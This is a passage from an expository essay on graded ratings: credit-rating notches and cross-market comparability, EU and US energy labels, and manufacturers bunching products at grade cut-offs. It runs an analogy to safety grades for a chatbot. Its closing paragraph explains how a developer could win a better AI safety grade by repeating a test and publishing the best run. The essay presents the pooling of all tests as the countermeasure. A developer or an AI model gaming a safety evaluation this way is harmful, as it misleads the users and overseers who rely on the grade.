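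Option prices fit this explanation. They implied smaller future swings in the companies' share prices after better-than-expected ratings, and larger swings after worse-than-expected ones.

Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, used the same change to study what companies did next. Bond yields had already partly predicted which companies would get better notches, so the market knew some of what the notches revealed. But borrowing costs then fell further for those companies than for the ones that got worse notches. The companies with better notches then issued more debt, relied more on debt relative to shares, invested more and accumulated less cash.

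These are differences between winners and losers, so they don't show that companies as a whole could borrow more cheaply. A price reaction also proves only that investors believed A3 companies would default more often than A1 companies. Still, investors acted on a difference of one or two notches even though they also had access to prices and accounts. If borrowers were spread evenly within a letter, dividing it into three equal steps would hide only a ninth of the variance that the single letter hides.

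### The same letter in different markets

Finer notches help an investor compare two companies, but they help less in comparing a company with a city or a structured security. A structured security repackages a pool of loans, such as mortgages, into slices that absorb losses in a set order. S&P's president told Congress in 2011 that the agency had always had one consistent scale for all of these. *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) tested such claims with Moody's data for 1980 to 2010. The Review of Finance, which published the study, summarises the results for bonds rated A.

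| Type of borrower or security | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all ratings | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 | 12% |
| Municipalities | 0.00% | 0.44 | −48% |
| National governments | 0.00% | 0.36 | −18% |
| Financial firms | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2% |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 | 36% |

A-rated structured securities defaulted about 53 times as often as A-rated corporate bonds. An investor who chose a structured security rated A1 over a corporate bond rated A3 because it was rated two notches higher would probably have bought the riskier of the two.

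The accuracy ratio instead measures how well the ratings rank bonds of one type by risk. It would be zero if Moody's had assigned ratings at random. Ratings can rank bonds well and still be too harsh or too lenient overall. Municipal ratings have the best accuracy ratio in the table, but they were too harsh, since Moody's later upgraded far more A-rated municipal bonds than it downgraded. Structured ratings were too lenient, with far too many defaults, and they ranked bonds not much better than chance.

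The zero for municipal bonds comes from a sample, while the other rows cover nearly everything Moody's rated. The figure for structured products was heavily influenced by the crash of 2007 to 2010. Thousands of mortgage securities depended on American house prices, so their defaults in the crash are closer to one very bad outcome than to thousands of separate ones. But the differences in rating changes also appeared outside the crisis, and they remained after Cornaggia and colleagues controlled for the bonds' issue date, size and maturity.

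Cornaggia and colleagues think the most likely causes are the agencies' incentives and real differences in the kinds of risk. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, and the agencies gave the most generous ratings to the products that earned them the most. In 2005 structured finance brought them 2.5 times as much revenue as corporate bonds. This evidence is circumstantial, because a boom in a new and poorly understood product could produce both high revenue and bad ratings without anyone biasing a rating. But if ratings were inflated simply because some borrowers are hard to assess, municipal ratings should have been among the most inflated, since municipal accounts vary so much. They were the least inflated.

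The agencies can fairly defend most of the table. The Global Treasurer's *Judging the Accuracy of Credit Ratings* (2013) cites S&P's yearly default studies, in which corporate and government ratings matched defaults closely through the financial crisis. This supports the ordering of ratings within familiar markets, but it doesn't justify an investor or regulator treating an A in one market as the same risk as an A in another. Similarly, a rater that gives "Good" to both chatbots and coding agents could show that the grade means the same risk for both only by checking how often "Good" systems of each kind go on to cause harm.

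### Moving the municipal scale in 2010

Moody's municipal ratings were harsh because they used a separate scale, which measured how likely a borrower was to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default. Moody's said it used this scale because municipal investors were highly averse to risk. Such investors want to distinguish between borrowers who hardly ever default, many of whom would sit close together near the top of the global scale. The separate scale distinguished these borrowers more finely but made their ratings less comparable with those of other bonds.

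A second natural experiment, this time in rescaling, began in March 2010, when Moody's announced that it would move municipal ratings to the global scale. Over four weeks that spring, it raised the ratings on more than $2.2 trillion of bonds by zero to three notches. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* counts more than 18,000 municipal entities whose ratings rose. Moody's said the change didn't reflect any improvement in their finances, and it kept ordinary upgrades and downgrades separate.

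*The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2015) compares municipalities that Moody's upgraded with those it didn't, over the three years before and after the upgrades. Moody's ratings rose by about half a notch more in the upgraded group. S&P's ratings of the same bonds showed no such difference, which suggests that the upgraded places hadn't simply become safer.

Interest rates on new bonds fell by about 0.4 percentage points more in the upgraded group, and the value of new bonds rose by about 22% more. The lower rate would save $18,000 a year on a bond issue of $4.5 million, the average in the sample. Local government employment grew by about 6% more in the year of the change, and private employment by about 3% more. In the published version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) estimate that each extra dollar of local spending raised local income by $1.90,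 at a cost of about $20,000 per job per year.

A fall of 0.4 points is surprisingly large for half a notch, given an average rate of only 2.8%. Some of it could reflect differences between the two groups of places that are unrelated to ratings. But employment and income had followed similar paths in both groups for two years beforehand, then diverged in the year of the upgrades.

Researchers disagree about why investors reacted at all. Higher ratings let banks and insurers hold less capital against the bonds, but Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, conclude that the ratings mattered to investors apart from any such rules. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* suggests that investors were fixated on the letter itself. Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and had published the procedure for converting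 most of the ratings before the change took place, so an investor who had followed this should have learned little from the new letters.

The two readings may apply to different investors. Yields fell most on bonds held mainly by members of the public, who were the least likely to know that a municipal A and a corporate A meant different things. The new letter gave them more accurate information than the old one, even though it reflected nothing new about the city.

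*The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* finds that the upgraded municipalities later disclosed less about their finances. A city with a better rating may see less to gain from disclosure, so making grades more comparable can leave readers with less of the detail behind them.

### The proposal to fix what a letter means

The SEC's 2012 study considered whether the law should require rating agencies to use the same terms, or to tie each letter to a range of default probabilities and losses under standard economic conditions. A letter could then have the same range for companies, cities and structured securities.

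The table of default rates shows the appeal of tying each letter to a fixed range of default probability. If A had to mean a probability between, say, 0.3% and 0.8%, investors could compare agencies' ratings directly, and an agency that gave an A to much riskier bonds would be breaking a published rule. A regulator could also base capital requirements on the letter without a separate conversion for each market.

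Opponents argued that a standard scale would push agencies towards the same methods, making a second opinion less useful to investors. The scale might also encourage investors to rely even more on ratings. Somebody would also have to choose the standard economic conditions, and that choice would partly determine who got an A, because a recession that ruins airlines may barely affect water companies.

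The rule would also be hard to enforce, for the same reason that very low rates of unsafe answers are hard to verify. Suppose a small agency has rated 200 bonds A, and their true default probability is 0.51%, the corporate figure above. There is a 36% chance that none of them will default, and if the true probability were twice as high, that chance would still be 13%. A record of no defaults would therefore be weak evidence that the agency had kept to the rule, and weaker still because real defaults cluster in recessions.

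The SEC staff advised against both ideas and preferred to make agencies disclose more about their methods and past performance. The Commission expressed no view on the staff's conclusions. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, who found the largest differences between markets, also doubt that rules requiring equal performance would work well. Disclosure has the advantage of letting agencies keep their current letters. A reader who knows that 0.5% of A-rated corporate bonds and 27% of A-rated structured securities defaulted can allow for the difference without a common definition of A, although only after the defaults have happened.

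### The dispute over private ratings

Until 2021, the regulators who set American insurers' capital requirements sorted bonds by rating into only six classes, one of which ran from AAA to A−. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) explains that this encouraged insurers to buy the lowest-rated, highest-yielding bonds in each class. The regulators replaced the six classes with 20, which follow the rating agencies' notches. Capital requirements now track risk more closely, provided that each notch is right. But a rating that is one notch too high can now reduce the capital an insurer must hold, whereas before it did so only if it moved the bond into a higher class.

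Insurers have bought many more bonds with private letter ratings. The agency shows such a rating only to the party that pays for it and a few others, but it affects an insurer's capital requirement in the same way as a public rating. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School studied 650 life insurers. According to Swedroe, in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, they found that the insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bonds.

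The Columbia researchers found that among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones were about twice as likely to have a loss within a year that insurers had to write off as lasting. They estimated the difference at 2.5 to 3.3 notches. Correcting the ratings by two notches would have raised required capital by about $4.5 billion in an average year.

KBRA, one of three smaller agencies that together supply about 86% of these private ratings, published a rebuttal by its executives Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that a write-off is an accounting event, not a default, and that the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. They add that the researchers inferred the gap in notches from the write-offs rather than observing it. They also object that the capital estimate lowers every private rating by two notches, although the strongest results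 came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of the privately rated holdings. Even with that cut, KBRA puts the extra capital at about 0.5% of what the industry already has.

KBRA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objections are reasonable. Drexler and Polacek's study, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published three months later, helps test two of them. It uses the bonds' later defaults instead of write-offs. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable public ones, or about one notch. Among investment-grade bonds alone, the gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches. The inflation therefore seems real, and it isn't confined to the riskiest tenth. But the studies disagree about where it is worst, and six years of data contain few investment-grade defaults.

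Drexler and Polacek found that the insurers whose capital requirements rose most with the change to 20 classes also increased their use of private ratings most. Insurers say they use these ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but if that were the main reason, the change shouldn't have affected some insurers' use of them more than others'.

KBRA's point about size is stronger. An error worth half a percent of American life insurers' capital won't cause the industry to fail. But there can still be weak firms behind an average, and the Columbia researchers found that the share of privately rated bonds at insurers owned by private equity firms was about 10 percentage points above the industry average.

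The dispute also complicates the usual advice about who should pay for a rating. Egan-Jones (2026), another of the three smaller agencies, argues that having investors pay reduces conflicts of interest. That is plausible for an investor who only wants to avoid losses, but an insurer can also gain from a generous rating.

Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, a Swedish news report, says that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or roughly one rating per analyst every two working days. The firm's founder, Sean Egan, attributes this pace to investment in technology, including AI. Some large investment firms, including Apollo and Carlyle, have stated in fund documents that they won't accept its ratings. Egan replies that the established agencies make mistakes too, citing Tricolor, which went bankrupt after receiving ratings equivalent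 to investment grade.

Insurance regulators have begun to doubt that a notch means the same thing at every agency. Bloomberg's *Insurance Watchdog Weighs Overriding Credit-Rating Companies* describes an early plan to review securities on which agencies differed by at least three notches. Some differed by five or more. Since January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to contest ratings they consider unreasonable. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that the regulators want to finalise their plan to vet the agencies before the end of the year. In 2024, more than 152,000 securities got their regulatory class automatically from an agency's rating, so checking the agencies is more practical than checking every security.

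### Letters compared with prices and models

Investors who distrust letters can use a continuous measure. One is the credit spread, which is how much more a bond yields than a government bond of the same maturity. A spread of 1.26 percentage points looks far more precise than a letter, but it mixes several things:

spread ≈ yearly default probability × share lost in a default + reward for bearing risk + reward for holding a bond that is hard to sell

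Insurers' new privately rated bonds had spreads 1.26 percentage points wider than comparable public ones. If that gap reflected only defaults, and lenders lost 60% in each, the private bonds' default rate would have to be 2.1 percentage points a year higher (1.26/0.6). The measured difference was 0.5 points over the whole period from 2020 to 2025. Investors may expect defaults that haven't happened yet, but Drexler and Polacek found that much of the gap compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. A seller of an entire issue would have to offer buyers an extra half a percentage point of spread if its rating was private.

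The other common measure is a default probability from a model. The economist Robert Merton proposed in 1974 that a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the debts fall due. In a simple version, with assets *V*, debts *D*, expected growth *μ* and volatility *σ*, the distance to default over one year is

*DD* = [ln(*V*/*D*) + *μ* − *σ*²/2]/*σ*

and the default probability is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *DD* standard deviations below the mean. Take a company with assets of $150 million, debts of $100 million, expected growth of 5% and volatility of 20%. Its distance to default is 2.18, which gives a default probability of 1.5%. If its share price then falls so far that the assets appear to be worth $130 million, the distance drops to 1.46 and the probability rises to 7.2%.

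The model can register that change the same day, while an agency's committee might wait weeks to see whether the share price recovers. An investor using the model gets a useful warning if the fall reflects real trouble, but if the price recovers within a month, the probability will have risen nearly fivefold and fallen back without any lasting change in the company.

For a decision about the next few months, the faster measure should usually be more accurate because it uses the latest news. Over ten years, much of that news will stop mattering, so a slower judgement may be almost as accurate. Neither measure contains all the information in the other. In 1982, bond yields partly predicted the new notches, and the notches then moved the yields. By Blackwell's theorem, some investors will therefore do better with one measure and some with the other, so it makes sense to use both where possible.

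The agencies argue for stable ratings because of how investors use them. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated above a certain letter, so a downgrade can force them to sell, and a reversal can mean buying back at a loss. The Global Treasurer therefore argues that ratings should be judged by long-run defaults and not by short-run price movements. Ratings can also affect the risk they measure, because a downgrade that raises a company's borrowing costs makes default more likely. The municipal upgrades of 2010 lend this argument some support, since interest rates moved after a change of letter that had nothing to do with the borrowers' finances.

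A scale with cut-offs also needs to respond more slowly than a score does. Suppose a letter changes at a default probability of 0.5%, and a model's estimate for one company alternates between 0.48% and 0.52% each month. A letter that followed the estimate automatically would change every month, even though the estimate barely moves. An agency can avoid this by waiting until the estimate is clearly past the cut-off before changing the letter.

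But an agency can also leave a rating unchanged because nobody has examined it closely. In the Columbia study, privately rated bonds lost value more often than publicly rated ones, yet agencies downgraded them less often. That made their ratings more stable, which was bad for insurers' policyholders.

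## Energy labels: what buyers take from classes and from numbers

Professional investors who doubt a credit rating can check it against prices and accounts, but someone buying a fridge usually has only a label and a few minutes. Energy labels are therefore a good way to study how ordinary readers use a grade when a more exact number is printed beside it.

### The two labels in the shop

An EU energy label shows a scale of coloured bars, from a green A to a red G, and a large letter for the appliance's own class. Smaller figures give its electricity use in kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year and details such as capacity and noise. The label doesn't show what the appliance costs to run.

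The yellow American EnergyGuide label has no classes. It shows the estimated yearly running cost in much bigger type than anything else (Davis and Metcalf 2014, *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*), and a bar shows where that cost falls in the range for similar models. Many American appliances also carry the Energy Star logo, which shows that a model met a set efficiency threshold. Before April 2008, a full-size fridge qualified if it used at least 20% less electricity than the federal minimum standard allowed (Houde 2018, *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*).

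Shoppers in the EU and the US can get both a grade and a number. The grade takes up the most space on the EU label, while the number does on the US EnergyGuide label.

### Efficient appliances that use a lot of electricity

An efficiency class takes account of an appliance's size and type. *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels* (Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist, 2015) explains that a television's class depends on the power it uses per square decimetre of screen. A 65-inch screen has about four times the area of a 32-inch one, so a 65-inch set that needs half as much power per square decimetre can earn a better class and still use twice as much electricity. Similarly, a large A-class fridge can use more electricity than a small C-class one.

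Grading fridges by efficiency relative to their size helps buyers who already know what size they need. If the classes followed total consumption, small fridges would fill the top ones, and a family that needed a large fridge would learn little from the letters. But the letters don't help a shopper who is still choosing a size, and who might save more by buying a smaller fridge than a more efficient one.

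EnergyGuide only partly avoids the problem. Its cost figure rises with size, but its bar compares only models of similar capacity, so a very large fridge can appear at the low-cost end. Heron's 3.2% is similarly limited because it doesn't account for the number of users. A rival chatbot with a rate of 1.6% and ten times as many users would give about five times as many unsafe answers, if people used the two in the same way.

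Waechter and colleagues tested whether the EU label makes people confuse efficiency with consumption. They tracked the eyes of 117 adults in Switzerland who each chose one of four televisions and one of four freezers. Everyone saw a table with each model's class and yearly consumption, and half also saw the EU labels. Half chose for themselves and half for someone who wanted to use as little energy as possible. These are the results for televisions.

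| Task | Share of looks at class | Share of looks at consumption | Chose the set that used least |
|---|---|---|---|
| For oneself, no label | 6% | 6% | 8 of 30 |
| For oneself, with label | 11% | 8% | 5 of 28 |
| To save energy, no label | 8% | 14% | 10 of 30 |
| To save energy, with label | 17% | 16% | 14 of 29 |

In Waechter and colleagues' study, people who saw the label looked at the class far more than people who didn't, but looked at consumption no less. The label repeated both facts, so there was also more to look at. It made no significant difference to how many people chose the model that used the least energy. These results support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that the label can lead people to disregard consumption.

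The study showed more clearly that many people struggled even when they were trying to save energy. In that group, 35 of 59 failed to pick the television with the lowest consumption, although they could see the figures. Only 9 of the 59 failed with freezers, so the difficulty may depend on the product or on the four models in the test. An earlier study by the same team found that top ratings could make people see freezers in general as energy-friendly, even though freezers use a lot of electricity.

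Most buyers in the European Commission's survey found the label easy to understand, but some of them may have thought that an A means low consumption.

### How much a letter changes what people choose

The choice of letters matters even when the appliances are the same. Before the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ to its television label, Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2010) collected 2,244 observations in a survey about buying televisions. Half the people saw classes from A to G, and the other half saw the same survey with the new classes. Energy efficiency had less influence on choices under the new scale. According to *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances*, published by ZEW, the research institute that coordinated the project, people were no longer willing to pay extra for an efficient appliance. The title overstates the result, because the study measured survey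 answers and not sales. The pluses might weaken the label because A+ and A+++ both sound excellent, while a C is clearly worse than an A.

Newell and Siikamäki (2013), in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, measured what each part of a label adds. They asked 1,214 American homeowners to choose between water heaters that differed in price and running cost. Each person saw one of 12 labels. They used these choices to estimate how much more people would pay for a heater that saves a dollar in future running costs. A buyer who wants to keep total costs down should pay a dollar.

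The value of future savings in today's money depends heavily on the discount rate. A saving of $100 a year for 13 years is worth $939 today at a rate of 5%, but $675 at 11%. Newell and Siikamäki estimated each person's own rate by asking them to choose between hypothetical payments of $1,000 in one month and a larger sum in a year. The median rate was 11%. They repeated the analysis using 5% for everyone, which is near the rates that US regulators use.

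| Label | Paid per $1 saved, at people's own rates | Paid per $1 saved, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost only | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| EnergyGuide | $1.04 | $0.70 |
| EnergyGuide with Energy Star | $1.50 | $1.23 |
| Yearly cost with a grade from A to G | $1.69 | $1.19 |

Adding a grade to the yearly cost roughly doubled what people would pay for the same saving. At a 5% discount rate, people went from greatly undervaluing the saving to modestly overvaluing it. At their own discount rates, the grade made them overpay by more than two-thirds. The researchers later revised some of these estimates, and Resources' *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior* puts the overpayment at about 35% at people's own rates and close to zero at 5%. Whether the grade corrects a mistake or causes one therefore depends on whether the impatience reflected in people's own rates is itself a mistake.

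These results don't describe the real EU label, which doesn't show running costs, and only about 100 people saw the grade. The experiment also tested EnergyGuide's bar, which, like a class, shows how a model compares with similar ones. Adding the bar and the yellow design to the plain cost figure changed the result by only a cent, from $0.80 to $0.81, so the bar had none of the grade's effect.

Numbers did better than the eye-tracking study might suggest. From labels that gave energy use only in physical units, Newell and Siikamäki estimated that people would pay 11.8 cents to save a kilowatt-hour, at their own discount rates, close to the average electricity price of 11.5 cents. Many people may have been willing to pay far more or less than that average, but it doesn't look as if people simply ignored the number.

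### Buyers who use the numbers and buyers who use the class

To find out who relies on what, researchers need choices in which the class and the numbers point in different directions. Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2017), in *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, created such choices for about 5,000 German households. In a slightly simplified form of their model, a buyer sees the gain from the more efficient of two fridges as

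*θS* + *τC* − *P*

where *S* is the saving in running costs over the fridge's life, *C* is the number of class steps between the two fridges, and *P* is the extra price. The buyer takes a share *θ* of the saving into account, and would pay *τ* euros for a class step whatever it saves. Someone who uses only the numbers has *θ* = 1 and *τ* = 0. Someone who uses only the class has *θ* = 0 and a positive *τ*. Both are zero for a buyer who ignores energy altogether.

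Each household chose between two fridges four times. The table covers three of the pairs. The savings are calculated over 14 years of use at 29 cents per kWh, without discounting.

| Classes | Extra price | Saving | Chose the efficient fridge | Chose it when the label also gave yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A++ and A+ | €30 | €4 | 66% | 61% |
| A+ and A+ | €70 | €162 | 71% | 78% |
| A+++ and A++ | €70 | €162 | 85% | 88% |

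In the first pair, the fridges used 153 and 154 kWh a year, on either side of the cut-off between two classes. Two-thirds of people would pay at least €30 more for the fridge in the better class, although it would save them about €4. When the label also showed a yearly cost of €43 for both fridges, 61% still chose the more expensive one.

The second pair offered a large saving with no change of class, and 29% turned it down, though not all of them were ignoring the numbers. Paying €70 to save €11.60 a year for 14 years returns about 14% a year, which an impatient buyer could reasonably refuse. But seeing the cost in euros raised the share who accepted by 7 percentage points, so some people must have missed the saving when it was given in kilowatt-hours.

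At most 34% of people can have used only the numbers, because anyone who did would have refused the better class in the first pair. Those who used only the class would have taken the cheaper fridge in the second pair, so they were at most 29%. The same people faced both pairs, so at least 37% must have chosen the efficient fridge both times. Many people therefore seem to respond to consumption and also pay extra for a better class.

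Andor and colleagues think buyers use the class as a shortcut. People who didn't know the price of electricity were 5 points more likely to pay for the better class in the first pair, and college graduates were 4.5 points less likely. Supporters of the Green party were no more likely than others to pay for it, which counts against the idea that people wanted to show concern for the environment. But some may have assumed that a fridge in a better class was also better made. People also find it easier to say in a survey that they would spend €30 than to spend it in a shop.

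Houde studied real purchases of full-size fridges from a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011. In that period, some models lost their Energy Star status, and electricity prices differed from place to place. If buyers care about the logo, a model that loses it should sell less, even though it uses no more electricity than before. If they care about running costs, they should buy more efficient models where electricity is expensive. Houde used such patterns to estimate how many buyers behaved in each way.

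Some buyers valued the logo far beyond the savings it stood for. Others, more often people with higher incomes, responded to local running costs and placed no value on the logo. A large share, especially among people with lower incomes, responded to neither. Houde assumes that a buyer uses one source of information or the other, while the German results suggest that many people use both. In both studies, though, some people were willing to pay much more for a class step than it saves.

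An energy class helps buyers who would otherwise ignore energy use, because it leads them to choose an efficient appliance without doing any arithmetic. But they can't tell whether the step between two classes is small or large, and they have no reason to prefer the more efficient of two fridges in the same class. Buyers who already compare consumption figures gain little from the class, except perhaps a shorter list of models to look at.

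A class can also harm people who would otherwise have compared running costs. Houde found that Energy Star both helps and harms buyers in these ways, so its effect on total energy use is ambiguous. If the logo disappeared and firms changed nothing, buyers would gain a few dollars each, on fridges that cost more than $1,300 on average. An earlier version of the study, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2014), estimated that buyers' imperfect information costs $12 to $17 per fridge.

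### When the number is wrong for the reader

EnergyGuide's cost figure assumes average American electricity prices and use, so although it looks more useful than a class, it can be badly wrong for air conditioners. Davis and Metcalf calculate that a typical window unit costs $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida. On the same assumptions, a label based on national averages would show about $157 in both.

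In one experiment, 2,440 Americans made three choices, each between three air conditioners. Half saw running costs based on national averages, and half saw running costs for their own state. People who saw state figures chose units whose total lifetime cost, including the purchase price, was $10 lower on average. The saving was nearly $7 in states where air conditioners cost least to run and $23 where they cost most. The average efficiency of the chosen units hardly changed, because people chose more efficient units where efficiency would pay off and less efficient ones elsewhere.

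Very few participants understood how the cost on their label was calculated. Of those who saw state figures, only 17% knew that the cost was based on state electricity prices, and more than half of all participants weren't sure which prices the label used. The labels invited people to adjust the figure for their own prices and use, but only a fifth knew how their state's electricity price compared with the national average. Davis and Metcalf think it may be rational not to bother, since each person stands to gain so little. But as a result, readers will probably assume a precise number applies to them even when it doesn't.

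An efficiency class can't be wrong in this way, because it doesn't include a cost estimate. But a buyer in Washington state also can't learn from it that an efficient air conditioner may never pay for itself. In 2009, Energy Star central air conditioners had their largest market shares in the Northeast and upper Midwest, although the savings would have been greater in the South. This suggests that the missing information matters, but differences in income or politics could also explain the pattern.

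### Do classes win attention or make buyers overpay?

This evidence may mean that classes influence buyers who don't respond to numbers. In the water heater experiment, the grade had a large effect even on people who could already see the yearly cost, and some of Houde's fridge buyers responded to the logo but not to running costs. The evidence could also mean that classes make people overpay for a letter and overlook real differences within a class. The best support for this second reading is the pair of German fridges that differed by one kilowatt-hour.

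Overpayment is probably less common in shops than in that experiment. Andor and colleagues designed the pair to isolate the value of the letter, and say shoppers don't find such pairs in practice. Manufacturers tend to design fridges that only just qualify for a class, so a step up usually brings a substantial saving. Among fridges of the same brand at two German retailers, the median difference was 45 kWh a year and €60 in price. Saving 45 kWh a year is worth about €180 over 14 years, so a buyer who looked only at the class would often have got a good deal.

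There is better evidence that people overlook differences within a class. The second and third German pairs had the same extra price and the same saving, but 14 percentage points more people chose the efficient fridge when it also had a better class. Some of that gap could arise because going from 120 kWh to 80 looks like a bigger improvement than going from 200 to 160. But 71% chose the efficient fridge even when the classes were equal, so most people didn't overlook the difference.

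Classes seem to do more good than harm for people comparing appliances of the same size, if the steps between classes are large. The case for classes is weaker for people comparing different sizes. The evidence from real purchases is also limited, because Houde's data are more than 15 years old and concern a pass line instead of a scale with several classes.

Putting running costs next to the class seems to reduce both problems. In the German experiment, it made people less willing to pay for an empty class step and more willing to pay for a real saving within a class. In the two pairs that resembled ordinary shopping choices, it raised the share choosing the efficient fridge by only about 3 points. *Putting a New 'Spin' on Energy Information* (Ceolotto and Denny, 2024) reports mixed results from earlier studies that converted energy use into money. When Andor and colleagues instead added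 a picture and details of capacity and noise, the share choosing the efficient fridge fell by about 2 points.

None of this is likely to help the many buyers in Houde's study who responded to neither the logo nor the running cost. A legal minimum can help them, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a label. The EU has set such minimums alongside its labels, and in 2012 it banned new fridges below what was then class A+.

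## What happens at grade boundaries and when the top grade fills up

Appliance makers know that shoppers will pay extra for a better grade, so they have a reason to design a fridge that only just qualifies for one. An improvement raises the grade by a full step if it takes the product past a cut-off and otherwise leaves it unchanged, whereas a score would rise a little with every improvement.

Suppose Heron's developer expects an extra $4 million a year in sales if the rating rises from Good to Very Good, which requires an unsafe-response rate of 2% or less. Good covers the four percentage points between 2% and 6%. If the rater published scores instead, and sales rose evenly by the same $4 million as the rate fell from 6% to 2%, each tenth of a point would add $100,000 a year.

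| Improvement | Gain with scores | Gain with grades |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% to 3.8% | $2 million | Nothing |
| 3.2% to 2.2% | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2.2% to 2.0% | $200,000 | $4 million |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | $500,000 | Nothing |

With grades, a developer at 2.2% would spend up to $4 million to remove 0.2 points, while one at 5.8% might be unwilling to spend anything to remove 2 points. But grades can also justify a large improvement that scores wouldn't. Going from 5% to 2% is worth $3 million with scores and $4 million with grades, so if the improvement cost $3.5 million, a developer would make it only if the rater used grades.

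### Bunching in cars and fridges

Some of the clearest evidence of bunching comes from the American Gas Guzzler Tax, the subject of *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010). The tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy gets worse. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon (mpg) owes $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. The steps average $800 per mpg, so a smooth tax would save a carmaker $80 for every extra tenth. The actual tax typically saves it $800 for the tenth that crosses a cut-off and nothing for the next nine.

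Between 1991 and 2009, 150 models were rated just high enough to clear a cut-off, and 99 fell 0.1 mpg short. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times. The imbalance was larger at 22.5 mpg, where the tax stops. Based on the overall spread of ratings, Sallee and Slemrod expected 57% of the models within 1 mpg of that line to be above it, but 82% were. Crossing that line saves $1,000 and keeps the car from being called a "gas guzzler", a label carmakers may have wanted to avoid regardless of the tax.

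Sallee and Slemrod also looked for bunching where there was nothing to gain from it. They found none at the same decimals among light trucks, which are exempt from the tax, or among cars too efficient to owe it.

Another test came in March 2007, when Canada surprised carmakers with taxes and rebates that changed in steps with fuel economy. Some 2007 models had missed a better class by no more than 0.3 litres per 100 km. Among those whose fuel economy changed in the next model year, 26 met the cut-off exactly or beat it slightly, and only three fell just short.

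Fridge makers behave similarly. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) tracked the full-size fridges on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2010. Most models just met either the legal minimum for efficiency or the Energy Star requirement. Energy Star first required fridges to use 10% less electricity than the legal limit, then 15% less in 2004 and 20% less in 2008, and each time models clustered at the new requirement. Few models exceeded the requirement unless the government had announced a stricter one. So Energy Star led makers to improve many fridges enough to qualify, but it may also have discouraged them from offering anything much better.

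A score also has cut-offs wherever the rater rounds it. American fuel economy labels show whole numbers, so a car at 29.49 mpg gets a 29 and a car at 29.50 gets a 30. Sallee and Slemrod counted city ratings from the three big Detroit carmakers that fell within 0.1 mpg of a rounding point, and found 296 just above and 168 just below. Publishing a finer number doesn't eliminate bunching, but it makes each step smaller, which weakens the incentive to reach the next one.

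### Better products or better measurements

A pile-up doesn't show whether the products in it have improved. A carmaker that needs another tenth of a mile per gallon can fit lighter parts, use a slicker lubricant or add a spoiler, all of which save the owner fuel. It can also fit a "skip shift", which forces the driver of a manual car from first gear into fourth at certain speeds. Many drivers think carmakers install it to reduce the tax, and they can buy kits that claim to disable it. A car with its skip shift disabled keeps its rating but loses the fuel saving.

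European energy labels offer a way to check, because makers declare their own figures and independent laboratories can test the same appliances. In *Cold case*, Goeschl (2019) compared declared and verified figures for 212 fridges and freezers sold before and after the EU introduced its label. Under the label, only the declared figures bunched at the class limits. Makers understated energy use most often near those limits, and the understatement for the average model was at least 13%. Before the label, Goeschl found no bunching and much less understatement. Random error doesn't explain this pattern well, because it would scatter declared figures on both sides of a limit.

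The American fridge data are harder to interpret, because Houde had to use the energy consumption that makers reported. Until 2010 a maker could certify a model by sending the government a list, and official investigators then found the process too lenient. Some of the bunching could be misreporting. But makers also launched new models and dropped old ones whenever the requirement changed, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had only been misreporting consumption.

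Even real improvements can be wasteful if they happen only near cut-offs. Sallee and Slemrod assumed that an extra mile per gallon was worth $800 to society. On that assumption, the late adjustments that carmakers made to cross a tax step caused a net loss of $10.50 per car, because a carmaker a tenth of an mpg short of a step would pay almost $8,000 per mpg for an improvement worth $800 per mpg. A smooth tax would have produced a net gain of $2.70 per car. This calculation leaves out the possible benefits of steps, which are easier to administer and to notice. Sallee and Slemrod also cite the economists Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen, who showed in 1985 that a subsidy with one step can achieve more per dollar than a smooth one because it spends less on people who would have acted anyway.

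A developer whose chatbot is near a cut-off could get a better grade without making the chatbot any safer. Suppose the chatbot's true rate of unsafe answers is 2.1%, and the Very Good grade covers rates up to 2%. On 10,000 random prompts, the chatbot has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 2% or less by luck. If the developer can take the test five times with fresh prompts and publish the best result, the chance is about three in four. American car rules prevent this by making carmakers report and average all valid tests. If the rater pooled the five chatbot tests in the same way, the chance would be about 6%.

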